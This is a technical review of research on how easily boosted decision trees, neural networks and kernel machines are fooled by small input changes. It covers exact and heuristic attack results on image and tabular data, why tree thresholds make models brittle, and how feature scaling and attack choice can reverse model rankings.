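We can't infer from these multiples how far the attacks on the tanh network overshot the true minimum distance. Projected gradient descent can follow the slopes of a smooth model, a considerable advantage over attacks that see only labels, so it may have come close. But it can also stop at a local minimum, and we can't tell whether it did without an exact result or a certificate. Because the network's distances are only upper bounds, a factor of about two is too small to show which model is harder to evade.

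Running the same heuristic attack on every model would not have solved the problem either. SignOPT overestimated the distance by a factor of 7.4 on the ordinary model and 1.9 on the other, so its estimates missed most of a nearly fivefold difference between the two models. An attack can work better on one model than another even when both are boosted trees, and the difference in how well it works could be greater between trees and networks.

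The same doubt applies to the RBF machine's first place. The model may be hard to evade, or gradient descent may be bad at finding its adversarial examples. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier findings by Goodfellow and colleagues, but they still call the RBF machine only "apparently" the hardest model to evade.

### One pair of digits and one small network

The researchers chose each model's settings to minimise its error on the test set, which also supplied the 100 evaluation images. The test errors in the first table are therefore probably a little optimistic. The larger concern for robustness is that many settings may have given nearly the same test error, and the selection did not favour the more robust ones. Both logistic regressions have an error of 1.5%, but a different penalty on the weights made one noticeably easier to evade. Similarly, another boosted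 model with five test errors could have been more or less brittle than the one the researchers attacked.

The comparison used one trained model of each kind, so the box plots show how distances vary between images but not between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained a boosted model with the original settings, and it also had very small minimal perturbations, so the brittleness of boosted trees is probably not an accident of one training run. There is no similar check on the network.

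A sample of 100 images is also fairly small. A 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the 40th to the 61st smallest distance, so small differences between models, such as the one between the network and the max-ensemble, could be due to chance.

The neural network was small even for 2015. Its three hidden layers imply about 52,000 weights, and it had no convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. The researchers also used neither pre-training nor dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a larger or differently trained network would have compared with the trees.

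Separating 2s from 6s is also an unusually simple problem, and it uses pixels, whereas boosted trees are mostly used on tabular data. Using only two digits probably didn't exaggerate the trees' weakness. With ten digits, an attacker can aim for any of nine wrong labels, and Zhang and colleagues measured an average exact L-infinity distance of just 0.014 on boosted models for the full MNIST task. Extra digits would also give an attacker more targets on a neural network, so the result doesn't show how the gap between trees and networks would change.

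The abstracts of the two versions differ. In 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues called boosted trees "consistently the least robust models" in their comparison, and elsewhere in the paper they wrote that boosted trees were even more susceptible to evasion than deep neural networks. In the 2016 abstract, they say only that boosted trees and random forests are "extremely susceptible to evasions". The evidence for the 2016 claim is strong, because the claim depends only on exact distances for the trees, and later exact measurements on the same digits also found very small distances. The comparison with deep networks relies on heuristic attacks against one small network, so the size of the gap, and possibly its direction, is uncertain.

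## What makes boosted trees brittle?

In the best-known explanation of adversarial examples, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the primary cause is that neural networks behave too linearly. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' non-linearity, or overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. If a network's score changes at a steady rate along each feature, an attacker can make many tiny changes whose effects add up.

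Boosted trees do not fit this account, because very small changes evade them even though their score moves only in jumps. Kantchelian and colleagues raise this objection, pointing out that boosted trees are easy to evade "despite their extreme non-linearity".

The objection refutes the idea that only locally linear models have adversarial examples close to ordinary inputs, because the trees are a counterexample. The distances for the trees are exact, so this counterexample holds whether or not the trees were really more brittle than the neural network in the same comparison.

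The brittleness of boosted trees shows that linearity can't be the only cause of brittleness in every kind of model. Linearity could still be the main cause in neural networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues claimed, while something else makes trees brittle. Part of the linear explanation also applies to trees, because the effects of many small changes can add up in any model that sums contributions from many features, whether those contributions change gradually or in steps.

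### Training scores splits by labels, not distances

Chen and colleagues point out that most tree-learning methods ignore the distances between data points when they choose a split. They score a split only by which training examples go left and which go right. This is true of information gain and Gini impurity, two standard measures of how well a split separates the classes, and of XGBoost's score, which uses the sums of the loss derivatives on each side.

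Suppose a node holds four examples:

| Example | Label | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | −1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| C | +1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| D | +1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.49 on x₁ separates the labels perfectly, and so does a threshold of 0.50 on x₂. Both splits divide the examples the same way, so they have the same score. But the first threshold is 0.01 from the nearest example and the second is 0.35 away. The software has to break the tie by some rule unrelated to distance, such as the order of the columns.

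Sometimes the split with the better training score is more fragile. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points in a plane. A horizontal line (a threshold on the second feature) classifies eight of them correctly. But all ten lie close to the line, so an attacker who can move each point within a small square can push those eight across it, reducing accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A vertical line classifies seven points correctly, however the attacker moves them within squares of the same size. Ordinary training selects the horizontal line because it classifies one more point correctly before the attack.

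Chen and colleagues constructed this example to explain their method, so it doesn't show how often such a choice occurs in real training. That depends on how many features separate the classes well but only by small differences in value. They call these non-robust features, a term from research on neural networks, where such features may also help explain transfer.

A fragile split can do more damage near the top of a deep tree than in a stump. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri note in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) that the left and right subtrees can be completely different models. A small change in the root feature can therefore replace every later comparison in that tree.

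### How small steps add up

Each tree in a boosted ensemble usually contributes only a little to the score, so the other trees can offset the ones an attacker flips, provided the attacker can't flip many at once. An L-infinity limit of ε allows the attacker to move every feature by up to ε, which may flip many trees together.

For stumps, the effects on different features simply add. If F_k is the sum of the stumps that use feature k, Andriushchenko and Hein show that the worst score within ε is

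min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ) = Σ_k min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of y·F_k(x_k + δ_k),

where y is the correct label, −1 or +1, and δ is the perturbation.

The table compares how far an attacker can move the scores of two hypothetical models by changing every feature by the same amount, assuming each feature has room to change that much. The first model has 100 stumps on 100 different features. Each stump's threshold is 0.01 away from the input, and crossing it moves the score 0.05 towards the wrong label. The second is a linear model on the same features, in which each feature's contribution also changes by 0.05 in total, but evenly as the feature goes from 0 to 1.

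| Change in every feature | Change in the stumps' score | Change in the linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When each feature moves by 0.01, the stump ensemble's score changes 100 times as much as the linear model's. If both models gave the input a correct score of 4, that move would change the stump ensemble's label, while changing the linear model's label would require moving each feature by 0.80. The largest possible change in score is the same for both models, but the stump ensemble reaches it when each feature moves by a hundredth of its range.

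A step function can be more robust than a linear one or far less robust, depending on how far its thresholds are from the input. If the thresholds were 0.30 away, a change of 0.10 per feature would not change the stumps' score but would still move the linear score by 0.50.

A real ensemble is less extreme than the example. Some thresholds are far from the input, and some jumps favour the correct label, so the attacker doesn't change those features. In deeper trees, the effects don't simply add. But the formula is exact for boosted stumps, and Andriushchenko and Hein used it to measure how brittle ordinary ones are. Their stumps for distinguishing the digits 2 and 6 had a test error of 1.7% and a robust error of 99.9% at ε = 0.3. For pictures of sandals and sneakers, the robust error was 100% at ε = 0.1.

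An ordinary stump model did better on photographs of two kinds of traffic sign, for a speed limit of 100 and for roadworks, with a test error of 1.1% and a robust error of 9.9%. But the permitted change was much smaller there, at 8/255 or about 0.03, so the three results can't be used to rank the datasets. They confirm that changes across many features can defeat a sum of stumps, but it's unclear from them how much of the effect comes from many small jumps and how much from a few large ones.

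### A high score is not a long distance

Boosting trains a model to have a large functional margin. For an input x with label y, this margin is y·F(x), where F(x) is the model's score. It is positive when the predicted label is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. Andriushchenko and Hein train with the exponential loss, exp(−y·F(x)), which falls as the functional margin rises. This loss doesn't include the geometric margin, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the predicted label changes.

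A stump that splits a single feature at 0.50, with outputs of −0.3 below and +0.3 above, correctly classifies a training example at 0.49 with label −1 and another at 0.51 with label +1. The loss on each is exp(−0.3), or about 0.74. Ten identical stumps raise the functional margin to 3.0 and cut the loss to about 0.05, but the threshold is still 0.01 from each example.

Boosting with this loss also gives each training example a weight of exp(−y·F(x)) when it fits the next tree. The two examples now have weights of 0.05, so they have little influence on that tree, even though a tiny change to either one would still flip its predicted label.

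In a linear model with fixed weights, an input's distance from the boundary is proportional to its score, so an input with twice the score is twice as far away. This doesn't hold for tree ensembles. The toy ensemble gives (0.10, 0.10) and (0.48, 0.30) the same score, but under L-infinity the label changes 0.39 away from the first point and only 0.02 away from the second.

Andriushchenko and Hein compare ordinary and robust models on small two-dimensional datasets. Both kinds classify every training point correctly, but the ordinary models' boundaries pass very close to some of the points. They also warn that earlier papers on "robust boosting" usually used "robust" to mean having a large functional margin or resisting outliers in the training data, neither of which guarantees resistance to evasion.

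The exponential loss can't be the whole explanation, though. The trees in a random forest aren't trained to increase a shared functional margin, yet forests were about as brittle as boosted trees in the exact comparison of 2s and 6s. Both methods choose split thresholds by labels, not by distance. Boosting's usual loss doesn't prevent small geometric margins, but the forest result suggests that the splits themselves matter more.

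### Where the thresholds fall

If nearby thresholds make trees brittle, they should be visible in the trained models. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted histograms of the thresholds in boosted models with trees four levels deep. They compared models trained normally, models trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples, and models trained with their own robust method, which accounts for the worst input change within ε when choosing each split.

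The table combines what they found in the histograms with the exact robust errors at ε = 0.3.

| Training | Thresholds | Robust error, 2 vs 6 | Robust error, 1 vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost all very close to 0 or 1 | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| With adversarial examples | Closer to the robust pattern, but many still near 0 or 1 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Robust | Mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 | 3.8% | 1.3% |

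More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't move one of these pixels past a threshold in the middle of the range, but can easily move it past a threshold close to its starting value. The robust model for 2s and 6s had a test error of 0.7%, against 0.4% for the ordinary model, so the safer thresholds reduced accuracy only slightly.

It is less certain why ordinary training tends to place thresholds near the ends of the pixel range. A threshold just above 0 separates blank pixels from those with any ink, and this split may well score better than the others by a few training examples. The faintest ink has a value of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a threshold halfway between that and 0 is only about 0.002 from every blank pixel.

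The robust errors follow the order one would expect from the histograms. But robust training changes which features the trees use as well as their thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein found that, on both pairs of digits, the robust models relied more often on pixels near the border of the image. The size of the jumps and the number of trees can also differ. A cleaner test would move an ordinary model's thresholds towards the middle of the gaps in the data, change nothing else, and measure the robust error again. Andriushchenko and Hein did not run that test, so the evidence for threshold placement is strong but does not separate its effect from those of the other changes.

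Datasets with only yes-or-no features offer another check, because the software can only put a threshold between 0 and 1, and it usually chooses 0.5. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured the average L-infinity distance to a label change for ordinary single decision trees, using 100 correctly classified test examples in each of ten runs. The distance was 0.50 on all six datasets with only yes-or-no features, but it rounded to 0.00 on *spambase*, an email dataset whose 57 features are all numerical. The training method was the same, so step functions and label-based splits don't always produce small distances, but they do when training can put thresholds close to the data.

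On the same six datasets, a method that gives features small whole-number weights had average distances between 0.10 and 0.22. This is probably the reverse of the earlier comparison between stumps and a linear model. A weighted sum changes with a fractional change in a feature, while a tree's output stays constant until the feature reaches 0.5.

These distances of 0.50 don't make the trees hard to evade in practice. A yes-or-no feature can't take the value 0.5 in a valid record, and switching one feature may be enough to flip the label. The result explains where small L-infinity distances come from, but it is little help in estimating how many features an attacker must alter.

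### When a few features carry the decision

Small steps adding up can't fully explain the results of the exact comparison. In the example with 100 stumps and a score of 4, the attacker must change at least 80 features to bring the score to zero. That model is very hard to evade under L0, although it is extremely fragile under L-infinity. Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted trees were fragile under both measures, with a median L0 distance of only eight pixels.

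A likely explanation is that a few features have large effects, as in the logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues don't offer this explanation for trees, but tree training could have a similar result, because each split uses one feature and the greedy search can pick the same few informative features in tree after tree.

Andriushchenko and Hein found this kind of concentration when they counted how often their boosted models split on each pixel. For the two traffic signs, all the models relied mainly on a few of the 3,072 features. The ordinary model ignored almost the entire image, yet its test error was only 0.9% and its exact robust error at ε = 8/255 was only 6.0%. This is consistent with concentration being a weakness mainly under measures that favour changes to few features. Under L-infinity, an attacker can alter every feature, so relying on only a few may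 even limit the damage.

Counting splits is an imperfect measure of concentration, because a feature used once with a large jump can matter more than one used often with small jumps. Neither paper tests whether forcing trees to spread their jumps over more features makes them harder to evade under L0. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because random forests also ranked at the bottom under L0, even though their random choice of features should spread their splits more widely.

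Spreading the decision more widely might also make boosted trees easier to evade under some distance measures. Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened model was harder to evade than ordinary boosted trees under L0 but easier under the other three measures. Perhaps the model came to depend on more pixels while its thresholds stayed close to the data, which would let an attacker combine more small changes. This fits the results, but Kantchelian and colleagues report only the changes in distance, not their cause.

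### Does separation between the classes guarantee robustness?

Another possible explanation is that the data don't allow a robust model. If two examples with different labels are almost identical, no classifier can label both correctly and keep those labels under small changes to each. Theoretical work describes the distance between differently labeled examples using r-separation. Roughly, data are r-separated if every two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example is then correct on every example and stays correct after any change smaller than r.

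For the digits 2 and 6, the data and the type of model both allow far more robustness than ordinary training produces, so neither is the main reason ordinary boosted trees are brittle. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees had the same depth as the ordinary ones and used the same pixels, but their robust error was 3.8% instead of 89.6%.

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that more training data need not close the gap, even when the classes are well separated. Its counterexample is a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into equal cells, keeps dividing any cell that holds too many training examples, and gives each cell the majority label of its examples. Empty cells get the label −1 by default.

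Suppose positive examples are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, negative examples are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, and the classes are equally common. The gap between the classes is wide enough for a classifier to withstand any change of up to 0.1. But with enough data, the histogram creates an empty cell from 0.25 to 0.50 and labels it −1. An attacker can then push any positive example above 0.15 into that cell with a change of at most 0.1. These are 40% of the positive examples, so a fifth of all inputs remain vulnerable no matter how much data the classifier is trained on, even though its ordinary accuracy approaches 100%.

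An ordinary decision tree would probably do better here. It would separate the labels with one threshold in the gap, and if that threshold were midway, at 0.375, it would be at least 0.125 from every example. But trees can have the same weakness, because a method that cuts space into cells must also label the empty ones, and test accuracy doesn't measure whether those labels are sensible.

Zhang and colleagues' attack results suggest that this happens in boosted trees, since the nearest adversarial examples were much closer to the original images than the cells containing training images of the other digit were. Most of these examples were probably in empty cells, because any training images of the original digit in the same cells would have been training errors.

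Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also give a condition under which separation and enough data do produce robustness. It applies to classifiers that take a weighted average of the training labels. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and may depend on where the training examples lie but not on their labels. Write wᵢ(x′) for the weight of training example xᵢ when the classifier labels the point x′. For every pair of distances 0 < a < b, the condition is that

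E[ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ a of Σᵢ wᵢ(x′) · 1[‖xᵢ − x′‖ > b] ] → 0

as the number of training examples grows, where X is a random input and the average is over X and the training set. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The sum is the total weight on training examples farther than b from x′. In words, distant examples must lose their influence at every point around a typical input, including points where no data ever fall. The corresponding classical condition for accuracy applies only at the input itself.

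If this condition holds and the data distribution is r-separated, the share of inputs classified correctly and robustly at any radius below r approaches 100% as the training set grows. Nearest-neighbour classifiers satisfy the condition if the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the number of examples. Kernel classifiers, which weight examples by similarity, also satisfy it if the similarity falls fast enough with distance and its range shrinks as the data grow.

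Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the prediction on a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, which were far enough apart for a classifier to be robust at a radius of 0.1. As the training set grew, the share of test points classified correctly and robustly approached 1 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.5 for the histogram.

The theorem doesn't show whether boosted trees are robust. Ordinary trees use labels to choose their thresholds, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions, and a boosted score is a sum of fitted corrections rather than an average of labels. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a method that fails it could still be robust.

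Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that if all features lie between −1 and 1 and the data are r-separated under L-infinity, some decision tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies every training example correctly, where d is the number of features. Their construction cuts each feature into bins about r wide, which also makes the tree robust around the training examples. But the tree can be very deep. For 784 pixels and r = 0.6 (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), the bound is 7,840 levels.

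They also prove that separation alone can't guarantee a small tree. Their example uses every combination of −1 and 1 on d features and sets the label by parity, so changing any one feature changes the label. The data are 1-separated, but a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ must have size at least γ·2^d. With 20 features, a tree that is right 60% of the time needs a size of about 105,000. Both results concern whether a suitable single tree exists, not whether ordinary training or boosting would find a robust one.

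Moshkovitz and colleagues can guarantee robustness for a kind of boosted stump model under a stronger assumption. They require the classes to be linearly separable with margin γ, meaning that some weights w, whose absolute values sum to 1, give y(w·x) ≥ γ for every example. They reverse features where necessary to make these weights nonnegative. Every stump then votes for +1 when its feature is at or above the threshold, so raising a feature can never lower the score.

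This makes the worst attack of a given size predictable. It lowers every feature of a positive example as far as allowed and raises every feature of a negative one. Moshkovitz and colleagues shift the training examples by γ/2 in those directions before training. If the model classifies a shifted example correctly, it also classifies the original correctly after any L-infinity change up to γ/2. A sum of boosted steps can therefore have a robustness guarantee if the data and the training satisfy these conditions.

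On real data, the guaranteed distance can be tiny. For the breast-cancer dataset, Moshkovitz and colleagues estimated that removing 3% of the examples made the rest linearly separable, but with a margin of only 0.0003. The guarantee would cover changes up to 0.00015. The average distance to a label change in the models they trained was 0.27, so the theorem explains almost none of the robustness they measured.

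## Does the comparison hold on other data and against newer models?

The 2016 comparison covered one pair of handwritten digits, but people mostly use boosted trees on tabular data. In 2019, Chen and colleagues published exact and heuristic distances for ordinary XGBoost models on eleven classification tasks, only three of which use images.

They scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1 and attacked only inputs the model classified correctly. They ran the label-only attack of Cheng and colleagues under L-infinity on every task. On the two-class tasks, they also ran the exact solver.

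| Dataset | Features | Trees | Test accuracy | Average change, label-only attack | Average change, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 96.4% | 0.215 | 0.201 |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 77.3% | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| cod-rna | 8 | 80 | 96.5% | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 98.0% | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.168 | 0.064 |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 99.2% | 0.024 | Timed out |
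| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 76.0% | 0.014 | Timed out |
| covtype | 54 | 80 | 87.7% | 0.061 | More than two classes |
| Sensorless | 48 | 30 | 99.7% | 0.023 | More than two classes |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 98.0% | 0.072 | More than two classes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 90.3% | 0.049 | More than two classes |

Brittleness also occurs on data other than images. On diabetes, cod-rna and ijcnn1, the average minimal perturbation moves each feature by at most 3% to 5% of its range. On HIGGS, 1.4% is enough, and the true minimum may be smaller.

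The exception is breast-cancer, where the boosted model had a distance of 0.201 with only four trees. The small number of trees doesn't seem to explain this, because single trees trained on the same data averaged 0.173. On diabetes the order was reversed, with 0.060 for a single tree and 0.047 for the boosted model. These differences are small and may not be due to boosting, since Chen and colleagues trained the single trees with a different split score.

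The label-only attack overshot the minimum perturbation by only 7% on breast-cancer but by far more on the digits, so its figures can rank datasets in the wrong order. They make models look harder to evade on the full MNIST task than on diabetes (0.072 against 0.060). MNIST is much easier by the exact averages, which are 0.014 for MNIST, as measured by Zhang and colleagues, and 0.047 for diabetes.

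All the models in the table are trees. Chen and colleagues write that trees, like neural networks, are easy to compromise, and the distances they report support the claim about trees. Finding out which kind of model is harder to evade on tabular data requires attacking both on the same datasets.

### Tabular studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies of tabular robustness leave trees out. The benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares attacks on tabular data using logistic regression, a plain neural network and two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked one small neural network trained on credit data. With a budget of 0.05 on standardised features, the fast gradient sign method lowered the network's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative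 one, from 0.735 to 0.658.

Baviskar adds that a user could swap the network for boosted trees without changing the rest of the procedure. But both attacks in that procedure follow the gradient, so the trees would appear perfectly robust.

Kazoom and colleagues attacked boosted trees directly, using label queries, and ran the same attack on neural networks. Their models included XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosted-tree package), a random forest, logistic regression and TabPFN. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It uses a set of labelled examples, called the context, to classify a new row without further training.

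The attack took steps of size 0.1, for at most ten iterations. On three of the five datasets, it succeeded on 100% of inputs for every model. On the forest-cover data, the success rate was 96.4% for XGBoost and 95.4% for TabPFN. On credit-card approvals, it was 95.8% for XGBoost and 96.8% for TabPFN. The order flips, but a gap of one percentage point hardly matters. The main tables list success rates and iterations but not the size of the changes, and models with success rates close to 100% can still differ greatly in the smallest change needed to evade them.

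The models don't rank consistently by number of iterations either. On the Titanic passenger data, XGBoost took an average of 6.4 iterations and TabPFN took 4.7, but on a dataset about balance scales, XGBoost took 5.6 and TabPFN took 7.6.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compares two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, with five smaller networks, XGBoost and a random forest. The study limited how far an altered record could be from the original and required it to obey the rules of its domain. The data covered possible phishing links (63 features), credit requests (28 features) and intensive care patients (186 features).

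The strongest attack, CAA, has two stages. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that penalises broken rules and repairs the record after each step. The second is a slower genetic search for small changes that satisfy the rules and lower the predicted probability of the correct class. On the credit data, with a perturbation budget of 0.5, TabPFN kept 8.5% accuracy and TabICL 10.2%, while STG, a network that learns which features to ignore, kept 52.6%.

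That spread is a problem for any general claim comparing trees with networks. All three models are networks and faced the same attack on the same data, yet one kept about six times the accuracy of another. If boosted trees scored 30% on this test, they would be much more robust than TabPFN and much less robust than STG.

For trees, Djilani and colleagues highlight that the altered rows they made against foundation models also fooled XGBoost and random forests. They conclude that foundation models are as vulnerable as trees and other deep models, and sometimes more so. CAA's gradient stage cannot work directly on a tree, but its genetic search could, because it needs only predicted probabilities. The models were also prepared differently. The foundation models ran mostly on default settings and read at most 10,000 labelled rows, while the other models came from TabularBench, an earlier benchmark,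 and had settings chosen over 100 rounds of tuning.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared XGBoost, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL under more equal conditions, on two network intrusion datasets with 75 and 114 features. Each model received the same 2,000 labelled rows, and the study repeated every run five times with new samples. All three models were highly accurate on clean data.

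Here too, the attack on XGBoost was a transfer attack. For each target, Nassiri and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate its predicted probabilities, ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent on the substitute, and fed the resulting inputs to the target. The L-infinity budget ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations. In most settings, the attack fooled the targets more often than random noise of the same size did. This confirms that the boosted trees could be fooled despite having no gradient, but it doesn't reliably rank the three models.

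In preparing their data, they removed every feature that could classify more than 97% of a sample correctly with a single threshold. This took out seven features from one dataset and one, which reached 98.9% alone, from the other. The removal matters especially for trees, because ordinary boosted trees would probably have relied heavily on such features. Dropping them is reasonable if they are artifacts of data collection, but the XGBoost model under attack may then differ a good deal from one trained on the full table.

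### A ranking that reverses between datasets

The clearest evidence that rankings depend on the data comes from a study that didn't include tree models. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with kernel machines, the family that includes the RBF support vector machine from the 2016 comparison.

Their results on images mostly agree with that machine's apparent first place. On the task of separating two kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, one kernel machine kept 70.3 percentage points more accuracy than a fully connected network at an L-infinity budget of 20/255. They repeated the tests with an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs, and it found no weakness in standard kernel machines that the gradient attacks had missed. All these attacks are heuristic, so the true distances remain unknown. The advantage did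 not hold on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where a convolutional network did about as well under L2 and better under L-infinity.

For tabular data they used CaFA, an attack that treats each type of feature separately and then adjusts the altered record until it satisfies rules mined from the data. They attacked a fully connected network, kernel ridge regression (KRR) and a recursive feature machine (RFM). KRR fits a weighted sum of similarities by minimizing squared error. RFM also learns how much each feature should count when it measures similarity. The next table gives accuracy, in per cent, on clean data and after the full attack at three budgets.

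| Dataset | Model | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Network | 94.8 | 42.0 | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Phishing | KRR | 92.6 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Phishing | RFM | 95.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
| Bank Marketing | Network | 87.8 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 64.6 |
| Bank Marketing | KRR | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Bank Marketing | RFM | 89.7 | 75.0 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Adult | Network | 84.3 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
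| Adult | KRR | 72.4 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 40.0 |
| Adult | RFM | 80.8 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on Phishing and Bank Marketing, and that the network is more robust on Adult, a dataset about income. The results on the first two datasets are more mixed than this suggests. On Phishing, only the RFM clearly beats the network, and KRR trails the network at the two smaller budgets. On Bank Marketing, KRR leads at every budget, but the RFM trails the network until the largest one. On Adult, the network leads both kernel machines by at least 13 points at every budget.

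Some of the entries can't be true robust accuracies. KRR's accuracy on Phishing rises from 31.1% to 36.8% when the budget triples, although a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The attack is heuristic, and the set of records behind each figure can differ because Yadav and colleagues count only records that satisfy the mined rules. Differences of a few points therefore mean little. These problems are less likely to explain the RFM's lead of 21.5 points over the network on Phishing or its deficit of 26.2 points on Adult, both at the smallest budget.

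They name boosted trees for future work. But if changing only the tabular dataset can reverse which of two kinds of model is harder to evade, a result favoring trees or networks on one dataset would be weak evidence about the next.

### The scale of the features

Pixels have a natural range, but a table may include features with different units, such as income in dollars and age in years. Researchers must therefore choose how to scale changes in each feature, and this choice alone can reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues divided each feature by its range, while Nassiri and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation.

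Suppose income ranges from 0 to 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 50,000, and age spans 80 years with a standard deviation of 16. For some applicant, the smallest change that evades a tree model is 20,000 in income, and the smallest change that evades a network is 4 years in age.

| Model | Change needed | As a share of the range | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | Income by 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
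| Network | Age by 4 years | 0.05 | 0.25 |

For the same two models, the network is 2.5 times as hard to evade as the tree model when scaling by range, but the tree model is 1.6 times as hard to evade as the network when scaling by standard deviation.

Unlike neural networks, trees use only the order of a feature's values. Replacing every income and every income threshold with its logarithm therefore leaves a tree's predictions exactly the same, but it changes the distances. Moving an income from 100 to 110 covers 0.00001 of a range of one million dollars, but about 0.007 of the range between the logarithms of 1 and one million. The tree's measured robustness can thus grow almost 700-fold with no change in its predictions. A network trained on logarithms would generally learn a different function, so both its predictions and its distances could change.

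Budgets with the same number may not be comparable either. Baviskar cites Kantchelian and colleagues among the precedents for a budget of 0.05, which in Baviskar's credit study is a twentieth of a standard deviation. Kantchelian and colleagues measured pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and searched for the smallest change without fixing a budget.

### Numbers and categories in one record

Categorical features make it harder to choose a measure of edit size. Software often stores such a feature as a set of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is on. Switching a record from one category to another then turns one column off and another on. That edit has size 2 under L0 and L1, about 1.41 under L2, and 1 under L-infinity. Counting the original features changed would also give 1.

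With an L-infinity budget below 1, an attacker who must produce valid records can't change any category. A model that relies on categories will therefore look robust at such a budget, but one that relies on numerical features may not.

Standardising adds another distortion. A column that is on in 10% of records has a standard deviation of 0.3, so switching it counts as a change of 3.3 standard deviations. Switching a column that is on in half of the records counts as a change of only 2. The attacker's real effort need not follow this pattern.

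The recent studies differ in whether and how they keep altered records valid. Nassiri and colleagues treat every feature as a number that the attacker can change freely, and they say that the altered rows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. Djilani and colleagues penalise violations of the data's rules and repair them. Kazoom and colleagues keep records valid, but their distance measure weights each feature by its influence on the attacked model's prediction, so distances for XGBoost and TabPFN are on different scales.

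Repairing the records so that they obey the rules can by itself change the order of the models. On Bank Marketing at the smallest budget, Yadav and colleagues found the network slightly ahead of KRR before the repair, at 90.3% against 89.5%, but behind it afterward, at 84.3% against 85.7%. These gaps are too small to say which model is better.

### Attacks that suit one model better than another

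The 2016 comparison used exact attacks on trees but heuristic attacks on a network, which made the network look harder to evade. On tabular data, the bias may well favor trees, because the gradient attacks that work so well on networks can be used on trees only by transfer.

Kazoom and colleagues reprint older results for credit-card approvals that hint at the size of the effect. A black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha (2021) fooled a decision tree on 32.4% of inputs, a shallow network on 62.4% and a deep one on 60.7%, so it succeeded about half as often on the tree. The newer attack by Kazoom and colleagues succeeded on 95.7% of inputs for a decision tree and 96.8% for TabPFN, so the tree had almost no advantage. The two studies used different models and may have allowed different changes to the inputs, so attack strength is only one possible reason for the smaller gap.

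The kernel machines provide a cleaner example, because the model stays fixed. Yadav and colleagues tested an approximate version that replaces the similarities with random features. On KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, it kept 84.6% accuracy against a gradient attack at a budget of 8/255, but only 30.1% against the attack that estimates slopes from outputs. A comparison that used only the gradient attack would have ranked this model far too high.

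Nassiri and colleagues' attacks may not be equally strong against every target, even though they used the same procedure for each. Their substitute is a smooth network, which may imitate another smooth model more closely than it imitates a sum of step functions like XGBoost. They check how often the substitute and target agree on clean rows, but two models can agree on every clean row and still have different decision boundaries. A low evasion rate for XGBoost could therefore mean that the trees are robust or that the substitute approximates them poorly.

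The random-noise control is useful because it needs no substitute model, but noise affects some models more than others. In the earlier example, each of the 100 stumps has a threshold 0.01 from the input and a harmful jump of 0.05. Noise spread evenly between −0.10 and +0.10 crosses each threshold 45% of the time, which lowers the score by 2.25 on average. In the linear model from the same example, upward and downward noise cancel, so the average drop is zero. Subtracting the success rate of noise from that of the attack may therefore understate how vulnerable the trees are.

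### Accuracy before the attack

An evaluator can measure accuracy under attack, which penalizes a model for the errors it already makes on clean data, or attack only the inputs the model classifies correctly, which removes that penalty. The two methods can rank models differently.

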